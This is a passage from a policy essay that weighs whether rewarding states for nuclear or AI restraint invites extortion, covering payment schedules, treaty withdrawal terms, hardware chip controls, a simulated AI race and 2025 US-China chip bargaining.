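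After the seventh payment, the state has 6 still to come and gains nothing by quitting, but after the eighth it has only 4 to come and would do better by quitting than by finishing. If it can choose when to quit, it will collect the ninth payment and then refuse to demolish the plant, for a total of 24 instead of 20.

Even the perfect inspections in this example do not solve the problem. Just before the demolition, the state could demand an extra 4 to finish. The payer would owe 6 for the last step, and would gain by agreeing if the demolition was worth more than 6 to it. The repetition claim can therefore hold even when both sides have done everything on time.

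Several changes would make finishing the better choice, but each creates a difficulty of its own.

| Schedule | Total for finishing | Most the state can get by quitting before the last step | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten payments of 2 | 20 | 24 | The state gains by quitting |
| Nine payments of 1.5, then one of 6.5 | 20 | 19.5 | The payer can keep the last 6.5 |
| Ten payments of 2, with a tenth of the plant demolished before each | 20 | 18.6 | The state gradually loses its leverage over the payer |
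| Ten payments of 2, with a penalty of 5 for restarting | 20 | 19 | Someone has to impose the penalty |

The payer may be tempted to withhold a large final payment, because by then it has everything it wanted. It could reassure the state by depositing the money in advance with a third party that both trust. Gradual demolition lowers the value of quitting by 0.6 at each step, but in Spaniel's models the state's ability to build also keeps the payer paying. Shavell and Spier found that ongoing benefits avoid the problem of a last payment, although the payer's obligation then has no end date.

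A penalty for resuming a halted program deters a state only if the state expects to suffer it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make such a penalty nearly automatic. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. By then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years, following the American withdrawal, which shows that even this penalty depended on governments deciding to trigger it.

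### What to buy and what to pay with

A freeze can stop a dangerous program quickly, and inspectors can easily check that a plant is idle, but the state can still resume the program. A rollback makes resuming slower and more expensive, but it takes longer and the state will want more in return. Giving the whole reward for a freeze will leave little to offer for the rollback, so it makes sense to set a separate reward for each.

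The form of the reward matters too. Nincic (2006), in *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, reports evidence that goods a country uses up have the most lasting influence, because it keeps needing more of them. Capital goods have the least, especially if they let the country make the payer's products itself. A government cut off from fuel oil feels the loss within months, but a factory is hard to take back. A power reactor is an intermediate case if it depends on imported fuel, as the North Korean reactors would have.

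The state receiving the benefits has the opposite interest. If it doubts that the provider will keep its word, it will prefer benefits that can't be taken back. One compromise is to make each benefit about as reversible as the concession. The provider could supply fuel in return for a freeze, an exchange that either side can end, and lasting goods in return for demolition.

Nincic also distinguishes rewards that simply buy a concession from rewards that change a government's motives. Trade, for instance, can strengthen people who would lose business in a new crisis, which gives a government that relies on their support less reason to cause one. This could reduce the threat to resume in a way that inspections cannot. But he expects such rewards to work mainly where a government's support at home is already weakening, a condition outsiders can rarely create.

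A payer also needs a baseline, a record of which plants qualify for payment. Suppose a state has three plants when it hears that the payer will give 5 for closing each one, and it then builds two more. Without a baseline, it could collect 25 for closing all five. If the payer had fixed the baseline before making the offer, the state would collect only 15 and would have wasted its money on the two new plants.

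The payer should set the baseline at a date before anyone expected an offer, or states will build plants in anticipation of one. Even then, inspectors who find a hidden plant may be unable to tell when construction began. The state may also refuse to close its two new plants without payment. A baseline deters states from building plants in order to be paid to close them only if the payer would rather lose the deal than pay for the extra plants.

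### Rewards for states that never built

Treaties can also reward states that never had weapons or programs that worried others, whereas special bargains go to states that have them. In *The Politics of Positive Incentives in Arms Control*, Bernauer and Ruloff (1999) ask whether it is sensible to "buy" cooperation from critical states. Their book covers the bargains with North Korea and Ukraine, as well as the incentives that major arms control treaties offer their members.

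Suppose a program costs 5, and states that have never started one receive benefits worth 12, which they lose permanently if they start one. A state that starts a program to collect the reward for stopping it must recover both the 5 and the 12, so it profits only if the reward exceeds 17. If abstainers received nothing, any reward above 5 would be enough.

The threshold rises if the state is unsure of getting a deal, and with an even chance the reward would have to exceed 34. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann told War on the Rocks in August 2026 that the path for countries seeking leverage from an ability to build weapons "can be rocky and uncertain." But the payer can undo much of this protection by restoring the abstainers' benefits in a settlement. In the original example, an additional reward of just over 5 would then make building profitable.

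Benefits for abstainers also make it less tempting to start a program just to be paid to stop. In the earlier example, an onlooker could start a rudimentary program for 11 and receive 12 for stopping it, a gain of 1. If it already received benefits worth 2 for abstaining, it would forfeit them by starting a program and end up 1 worse off.

The Nonproliferation Treaty offers a bargain of this kind. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and they do not need to start a weapons program to qualify.

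South Korea's experience suggests that the threat of losing existing benefits can restrain a state. In 1975 it was seeking nuclear weapons and wanted to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. According to Drezner, it strongly hinted that it would abandon the effort for a reward and asked Washington for $1.5 billion in military loans. The United States refused and threatened to stop $275 million in export loans, $227 million in loan guarantees, and the sale of a reactor. South Korea canceled the plant in January 1976.

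The United States could make that threat because it was already helping South Korea build nuclear power stations. Drezner argues that a new benefit would have rewarded President Park Chung Hee for starting a secret weapons program. Still, Washington had promised $1.5 billion in military aid in 1971 to make up for withdrawing some of its troops, and this had not kept Park from starting the program.

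The treaty's bargain has a more basic weakness, because its benefits can include latency, meaning the technical means to move closer to a bomb. Members may enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel under inspection. A state that uses these rights fully therefore gains a capability it could later threaten to use or offer to give up.

Governments have tried to replace those technologies with safer benefits. ISAB (2008), a board that advised the U.S. State Department, discussed an "Attractive Offer" that the IAEA would administer. The agency would find suppliers of reactors and fuel for countries that accepted wider inspections and promised not to enrich or reprocess. A country would receive these benefits whether or not it had ever threatened to build a weapon.

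Other proposals asked for less. The Congressional Research Service (2012) describes some offers that required a country to formally renounce enrichment and reprocessing, some that relied on an informal understanding that it would not operate such plants, and some that imposed no restrictions. It was unsure whether any of these offers would persuade developing countries to give up what they saw as a right. South Africa, Brazil and Argentina had opposed one fuel-supply plan on those grounds, according to *Preventing the Spread of Enrichment and Reprocessing*.

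The Agreed Framework also made compliance less attractive relative to violation. North Korea was to receive two reactors on an interest-free loan after breaking its inspection obligations, while states that had kept theirs generally had to buy reactors on commercial terms. Benefits open to every compliant state cannot discourage extortion if a state can get a much better version by causing a crisis.

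### Buying out a program at the earliest stage

*Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) proposes that the United States offer allies substantial political, economic and military help to give up their interest in enrichment and reprocessing before they have built anything. Washington had asked several governments to renounce both technologies in return for nuclear cooperation. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were hard to persuade. Volpe recommends offering this help because countries could increasingly buy nuclear technology from France, Russia or eventually China, and because punishing allies would also hurt the United States.

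Volpe expects such offers to succeed only at the earliest stage, before a country has capabilities that would be difficult or expensive to trade away. He thought Saudi Arabia and Jordan were promising candidates, but not Japan and South Korea, whose nuclear industries were already mature. This fits his broader argument that a promise of restraint is harder to give once a program has matured.

An early buyout also comes before the state's leverage peaks. In the earlier illustration of Volpe's theory, the most the payer should offer rose from 5 to 45 once the first plant was running, so paying somewhat more than 5 at the start could still save money.

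Volpe concedes that his proposal carries a "high risk of moral hazard." The abstainer example shows why. A cost of 5 somewhat deters governments from building a program just to sell it, but announcing an interest in enrichment costs almost nothing. If the announcement costs 1, a government receiving 12 for abstaining would gain from any buyout above 13, even if it lost its ordinary benefits. Inspectors could confirm that it had no enrichment plant, but it would have had none before the announcement either.

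The payer could reduce this risk by offering the same package to every ally without a plant, whether or not it had expressed interest in one, but the total cost would be much higher. Volpe also expects many developing countries to object if Washington insists on legally binding renunciations, so he favors giving American negotiators flexibility over the terms. Flexible terms may win more agreements, but they give each government a reason to bargain for an exception.

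Another response is to keep payments secret. *Covert Positive Incentives as an Alternative to War* (2018) argues that hidden incentives avoid the moral hazard concern because other states cannot see them. But secrecy would do little to stop the recipient from asking again. It also conflicts with open benefits and public verification, and a leak could make onlookers wonder how many other governments had been paid.

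Drezner gives a reason to doubt that governments will make many early offers. A government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to deliver a reward that works. With an ally, it often has existing aid that it can threaten to stop. With an adversary, it worries that a reward will strengthen a future opponent, so it tries threats first and offers a reward only if they fail. By then the program may be well past the stage at which Volpe would have governments buy it out.

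### Disputes, preconditions and caps

Making a reward depend on verification gives the side offering it a new way to avoid delivering it. Drezner warns that when actions are hard to observe, that side may be "tempted to cry foul" even if the other has kept its word. Honest mistakes can also hold up a reward that has been earned. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test after unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea. It maintained the accusation for several months despite Russian denials, until outside experts examined the data and ruled out a nuclear blast. If a reward had depended on Russia's restraint, Washington could have withheld it during those months.

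The parties can reduce this danger by agreeing on tests before the first payment and letting an independent body judge the results. Negotiators in the Six-Party talks left the details of verification for later and then could not agree on them. The payer could also continue any payments that are not in dispute. But an independent judge cannot make a legislature provide the money. Martin notes that in 1998 the IAEA expressed confidence that North Korea had frozen the five plants covered by the Agreed Framework. Yet the deal was beginning to unravel by the end of that year, partly because both sides had tied it to other disputes.

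A state offering rewards may try to protect itself by demanding every concession first, but the other state may then refuse any deal. Hibbs and McGoldrick (2013), in *A Realistic and Effective Policy on Sensitive Nuclear Activities*, argued that the United States should not require every new nuclear partner to renounce enrichment and reprocessing by law. For an adversary, accepting full inspection at the start can itself be a large concession. North Korea feared that inspectors would reveal its defenses to the United States. Drezner considers this fear plausible because American planners later used information from UN weapons inspections in preparing to bomb Iraq in 1998.

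A weaker deal may then be better than none. *The Price of Peace* (Cortright 1997) discusses the moral hazard of incentives and presents cases in which they succeeded after threats, sanctions or force had failed or looked too dangerous. Those cases support offering rewards in some emergencies, but they do not show whether the rewards encouraged later emergencies. A government that cannot get full disclosure could start with a small reward for a freeze at the known plants and make larger rewards depend on wider access.

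A cap on late rewards is also hard to keep, as the earlier example of a vow to pay no more than 25 showed. Suppose the payer in the example with abstainers caps the reward at 17, but would pay 20 to avoid 100 in damage from a bomb. A state that expected to get 20 would build, since it would net 15 after the cost of 5, more than the 12 it would get for abstaining.

Raising the abstainers' benefits to slightly more than 15 would remove that temptation. Doing so for ten states would cost just over 150, compared with 200 for ten late deals. But it would be a poor bargain if only one or two of the ten would ever have built. If the benefits were reactors and fuel supplied at a profit, they could cost the payer much less than they are worth to the recipients, but a state that does not want nuclear power would need some other benefit.

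A promise to match later terms, like the one the United States made to the Emirates, might also help. Suppose five states have settled for 12 each, and the payer must raise all of them to 15 if it gives a holdout 20. The late deal would then cost the payer 35, which gives it a stronger reason to refuse, but it would still pay to avoid 100 in damage. The promise would protect states that settled early from losing out without keeping the payer within the cap.

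## Rewards for restraint in AI agreements

No government is publicly known to have received a reward for limiting AI yet, so any judgment about such rewards has to rest on proposals, how AI differs from nuclear technology, and recent bargaining over computer chips.

Most proposals would limit training, the process by which companies create an AI model. Training takes an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, which are easier to track than ideas. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

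### What states would get

The most detailed offer comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, a threat to human survival. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some near-leading models of 2025 had needed. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared facilities where inspectors could check their use.

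The main benefit to each of the two leaders would be that the other stops too. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other states with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Normally, only members could buy AI chips. Members could also make and run chips without fearing that the coalition would act against them, which in Pauly's terms is a coercive assurance.

Earlier proposals include similar incentives. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests giving AI technology or computing power only to states that take part, and restricting AI imports from countries that an international body has not certified. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes combining a broad moratorium with a single multinational project, whose members would influence its direction and share its benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that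 past security agreements often offered benefits to persuade states to join or remain.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for AI development, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. A provider could make any of these depend on compliance with safety rules. The paper discusses coercion as a major challenge, but by the provider, which might use the benefits to pressure weaker states.

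Members would receive these rewards whether or not they had ever had a dangerous program, so a state would not need to create a threat to qualify. This partly addresses the risk of extortion. But Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the treaty's governing council, where every member has a veto. A state that wanted a seat would then have a reason to acquire leverage first.

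The proposal comes closest to the critics' concern where it covers a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. To prevent this, the council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment unanimously, after assessing the risk that the recipient would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The council could also cap chip production so that no member could stockpile enough chips to race ahead after withdrawing.

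### Leaving the agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that a member could leave on 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it pursued superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members could still act against it, using force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues did not readily find such strict exit terms in earlier treaties, and they concede that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the Nonproliferation Treaty.

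*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends much easier terms. The agreement would last five years, while a new organization worked out when members could safely relax the limits. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave sooner on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

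Finke chose four months so that members could respond in time if a non-member suddenly acquired enough chips to match the leaders. Members would need to respond before the non-member finished its data center, and the fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

An extortioner could also use the same short notice. It could announce its departure, as North Korea did from the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1993, then start building and offer to stay in return for a reward. Under the stricter draft, a member that tried this would have to give up its chips by the end of the year. It would therefore lose a lot by bluffing, but only if other members could force it to hand the chips over.

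The conditions for relaxing an agreement can also give someone leverage. Finke points out that if the limits would loosen after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. If the limits would loosen only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country would have considerable influence over how long they lasted, and could presumably ask for something in return for joining.

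### A reward that adds to the danger

Chips given as a reward would help the recipient build what it had promised not to build, far more directly than fuel oil helped North Korea. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. If larger chip clusters were equally efficient, a state that received 10,000 H100s could complete the same prohibited run in a little over a day. The reward would be safe only as long as someone could supervise the chips or switch them off.

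| Reward | Can the provider take it back? | Does it help the recipient build advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, almost immediately | Somewhat, if the model can help with research |
| Time on chips in another country | Yes | Yes, unless the host limits what they run |
| Chips | Only if the recipient returns them or the provider can disable them | Yes, for a few years |
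| Chipmaking equipment | Only with the recipient's cooperation or by force | Yes, for many years |
| Model weights | No, because the recipient can keep a copy | Yes |
| Money | No, once the recipient has spent it | Indirectly |

Continued access to a model or a foreign data center is the closest equivalent to the fuel oil the United States sent to North Korea, since the recipient loses it soon after breaking the deal. But a government that distrusts the provider will prefer chips or weights for that reason. Chips also fit Schwarz and Sonin's pattern, in which payments lead to larger demands, better than anything North Korea received from the United States.

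AI's civilian value also raises the price of restraint. In the earlier butter-for-bombs illustration, the payer's saving disappeared when the weapon cost nothing to build. Companies expect to profit from building more capable AI, so a state may gain on net by allowing it. A government that gives up those profits can reasonably ask for compensation, which would be hard to distinguish from extortion. However, the payer in the illustration loses only influence when the other state builds. A payer that feared extinction would have much more to gain from a deal.

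A rollback is harder to define for AI than it was for North Korea's nuclear program, because North Korea could in principle have shipped its fuel rods abroad. Researchers cannot return what they have learned, and a state that deletes a model's weights cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

Private companies own many of the chips and employ many of the people who know how to use them, so a government's ability to keep its promise depends partly on its control over those companies. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips under supervision. They note that the Constitution would require the U.S. government to compensate owners if it had to take the chips. If owners expected full compensation, that would create moral hazard even without any threat, because they would have less reason to avoid buying chips that a treaty might soon restrict.

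### Building before bargaining

AI strengthens the delay claim because a state can profit while it waits. In the earlier illustration, a state settled for 10 because waiting for a late deal of 25 was worth only 9. If it earned 2 from its data centers while it waited, instead of losing 3 to sanctions and other risks, waiting would be worth 14, and the payer would have to offer more than 14 for an early deal. The state might build data centers even if it expected no deal, so a new one would be weak evidence of extortion.

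The draft treaty would add to the temptation by letting members keep running models trained before it took effect, including those above the new limit. A government that expected the treaty would therefore have a reason to finish its largest training run first. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They would cap further training of these models at 10²³ calculations but would not try to ban their use, partly because developers have already released many of the weights.

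Stockpiling chips is a less attractive way to prepare. AI chips usually remain useful for only a few years, while plutonium keeps its value much longer, so a state that bought chips mainly to trade them away would have to find a buyer quickly. The draft would require members to register large groups of chips within 120 days, but registration would not distinguish chips bought for business from those bought for bargaining. A payer could set a baseline date, as for nuclear plants, but it would have to stick to that date while chips bought later kept running.

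A late deal would also be harder to verify. If a model can do dangerous work as soon as someone runs it, inspectors have to monitor its use as well as the training of new models. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive controls, and warn that governments may build secret data centers if negotiations take too long. As in Volpe's account of nuclear leverage, a government hoping to be rewarded would do best to stop while others could still believe its promise. But AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

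The end of an agreement creates a similar problem. Finke notes that developers confident that members would not renew a fixed-term agreement could use the remaining time to prepare for faster work. A state could have a data center ready on the day the limits expired and ask for a larger reward to extend them.

### Who could make the threat

Few states could credibly threaten to build the most advanced AI. Dennis and colleagues found that, as of January 2025, it was being developed mainly in the United States and China, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing it. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to reach the level where they stopped.

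The supply of chips explains much of this concentration. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but most other countries would have to buy the means to make a threat from the coalition they hoped to threaten. A would-be nuclear extortioner also needs foreign equipment, but several suppliers and smuggling networks have sold it over the decades.

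Released weights weaken this barrier. The strongest downloadable models now come mostly from Chinese companies, so they probably trail the leading models by roughly seven months. A state could start from one of these models instead of training its own. It could reach the limit on further training of an older model in about 73 days with 16 H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

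A state with a modified public model could offer little in return for a payment to stop. Everyone else who had downloaded the model would still have the same weights, so the payment would not remove any danger they posed. The payer would therefore gain much less than it would from paying to close the only reactor of its kind.

The number of possible extortioners also depends on how much training computation a model can use before an agreement regulates it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the lowest threshold in less than a day but would need about 20 years to reach the highest. More states could threaten to cross a low threshold, but models that small have so far seemed harmless, so a sensible payer would offer nothing to prevent them.

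Imitation can matter even when there are few possible imitators. In the earlier example with three capable onlookers, a deal was a mistake only if it raised each one's chance of starting a program by more than 67 percentage points. If each new program did ten times as much damage, that threshold would fall to about 7 points. Stopping the first program would probably be worth more too, which would raise the threshold again.

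### How quickly a paused program could resume

The claim that rewarding restraint invites repeated brinkmanship looks strongest for AI because a state that pauses can keep its chips, models and researchers. North Korea's small reactor took about a year to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. A data center with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of the size the draft treaty prohibits in under three hours, and one 100 times larger in about 12 days, if the chips worked as efficiently as in a small group. The state would also need data, a working training program and staff, but it could have these ready. A state without a data center would need longer, since the fastest planned construction of a very large one takes about a year.

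A pause can also become more valuable without any visible change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations would take about 4 × 10²³, which is below the level the treaty bans. The state would give up more each year by leaving the same chips idle, so it could demand a higher payment for the same promise without acting in bad faith. Critics would find it hard to tell this from extortion.

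For this reason the draft restricts both training and research on better methods. The research restrictions would slow growth in what each chip can do, but inspectors would have to judge what people were working on. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose interviews and whistleblower protection. Neither would give inspectors as clear a result as a seal on a reactor does.

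Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time far more. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against destruction because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can supervise the chips. A state that accepted supervised chips would keep its income and its ability to threaten to resume.

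### What controls on chips could do

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, describe a chip with an additional processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. Inspectors could use such a device to confirm, without seeing all of a data center's commercial secrets, that it had not carried out a prohibited training run. If the chip also needed regular license renewals, a provider could effectively rent out computing power instead of giving it away. A state that broke the agreement would lose the use of the chips when the license expired, even if it refused to return them.

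This would help most against repeated brinkmanship. A state's threat to resume AI development is weaker if its chips would stop working soon after it left the agreement. It would also make chips a safer reward for states that never built advanced AI, since they could use the chips for hospitals or translation but not for a large training run.

The controls would do less to address delay. Companies already own large numbers of chips without them, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could stockpile such chips or secretly make more. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that controls strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. A state that bought ordinary chips before then would have a stronger bargaining position than one that waited for chips with the controls.

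Someone would also have to check the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one finished chip in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised chips into its output, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Large-scale cheating would therefore be risky, especially with other safeguards in place. But a thief might need to break into only one device to copy a powerful model, and no control on the original chips could recover the stolen weights.

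Whoever issues the licenses also gains leverage, and could threaten to withhold the next one unless the recipient agreed to something unrelated, much as the U.S. Congress added missile conditions to oil deliveries to North Korea. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. This would deter withdrawal, but each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a trade dispute. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk but slow the penalty.

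Chips can record how much computing someone did, but not whether the resulting model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite a British government institute's warning that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Anyone paying for restraint can therefore verify a limit on computing more reliably than the safety of an AI system.

### Rewards in a simulated race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties in a simulated AI race. Developers in a population of 100 meet in pairs and compete for a large prize. Some always take safety precautions, which cost money and hold their speed at 1. Others never do and move faster, for example at 1.5. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy those who do better.

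At those speeds, the group does better with precautions if the chance of disaster is above 33 percent, but developers tend to adopt them only above 78 percent. Between the two figures, each developer's interest conflicts with the group's.

Han's team then added careful developers who could slow a careless rival or speed up a careful one, in either case by slowing themselves down. In that middle range, penalties usually reduced carelessness at least as well as rewards. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more. For example, if a reward slowed the giver by 1.5 and sped up the recipient by 3, careful developers who rewarded each other would have the advantage over careless ones once the chance of disaster passed about 44 percent.

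Developers who gave rewards remained rare because others could take precautions and accept rewards without giving any. But rewards had a clear advantage over strong penalties when disaster was unlikely and fast development was better for everyone, because the penalties could suppress fast development and rewards did not.

The simulation gives some support to combining rewards with penalties, but it does not test the critics' objection. Developers in the simulation cannot threaten to be careless to get a reward, and a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so the others have no reason to offer a reward to prevent one. The reward also makes its recipient develop AI faster, which is useful in a race toward safe products but could defeat the purpose of an agreement to stop.

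### Chips, magnets and talks

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. That month the United States blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier American export rules. In July Nvidia said the U.S. government had promised to license the sales. Howard Lutnick, the U.S. commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a trade deal over magnets.

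The two governments made a similar exchange that autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies mostly owned by blacklisted firms. In October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, each side suspended its new measure for a year.

Critics argued that with these documented concessions, the United States had rewarded Chinese pressure and taught China to use it again. The timing fits that account, because China obtained relief in July and imposed a larger restriction in October. But the United States had also imposed new restrictions shortly before trading them away, so each government could accuse the other of the same tactic. Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales, and some American officials argued that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

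The critics' case is weaker for the more powerful H200 chip. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, with the U.S. government taking 25 percent of the revenue. He announced no Chinese concession in return, so anyone who calls the decision a reward for restraint on rare earths is guessing at his motives.

In these trades, China was rewarded for easing controls on minerals, not for limiting AI, and the chips it could buy in return would help it develop AI faster. The trades still show that both governments will bargain with access to AI chips, and that a government can offer to trade away a new restriction within months of imposing it.

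American deals in the Persian Gulf come closer to the proposals. In November 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. This access to computing power was conditional, but the conditions covered chip security and reporting, and the purpose was to expand AI in both countries.

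Talks about AI itself have barely begun. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after another summit between Trump and Xi, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune. Neither the channel nor the dialogue commits either government to limit AI or rewards it for doing so. If the talks turn to limits, the bargaining of 2025 gives each side a reason to impose a new restriction beforehand that it can then offer to lift.
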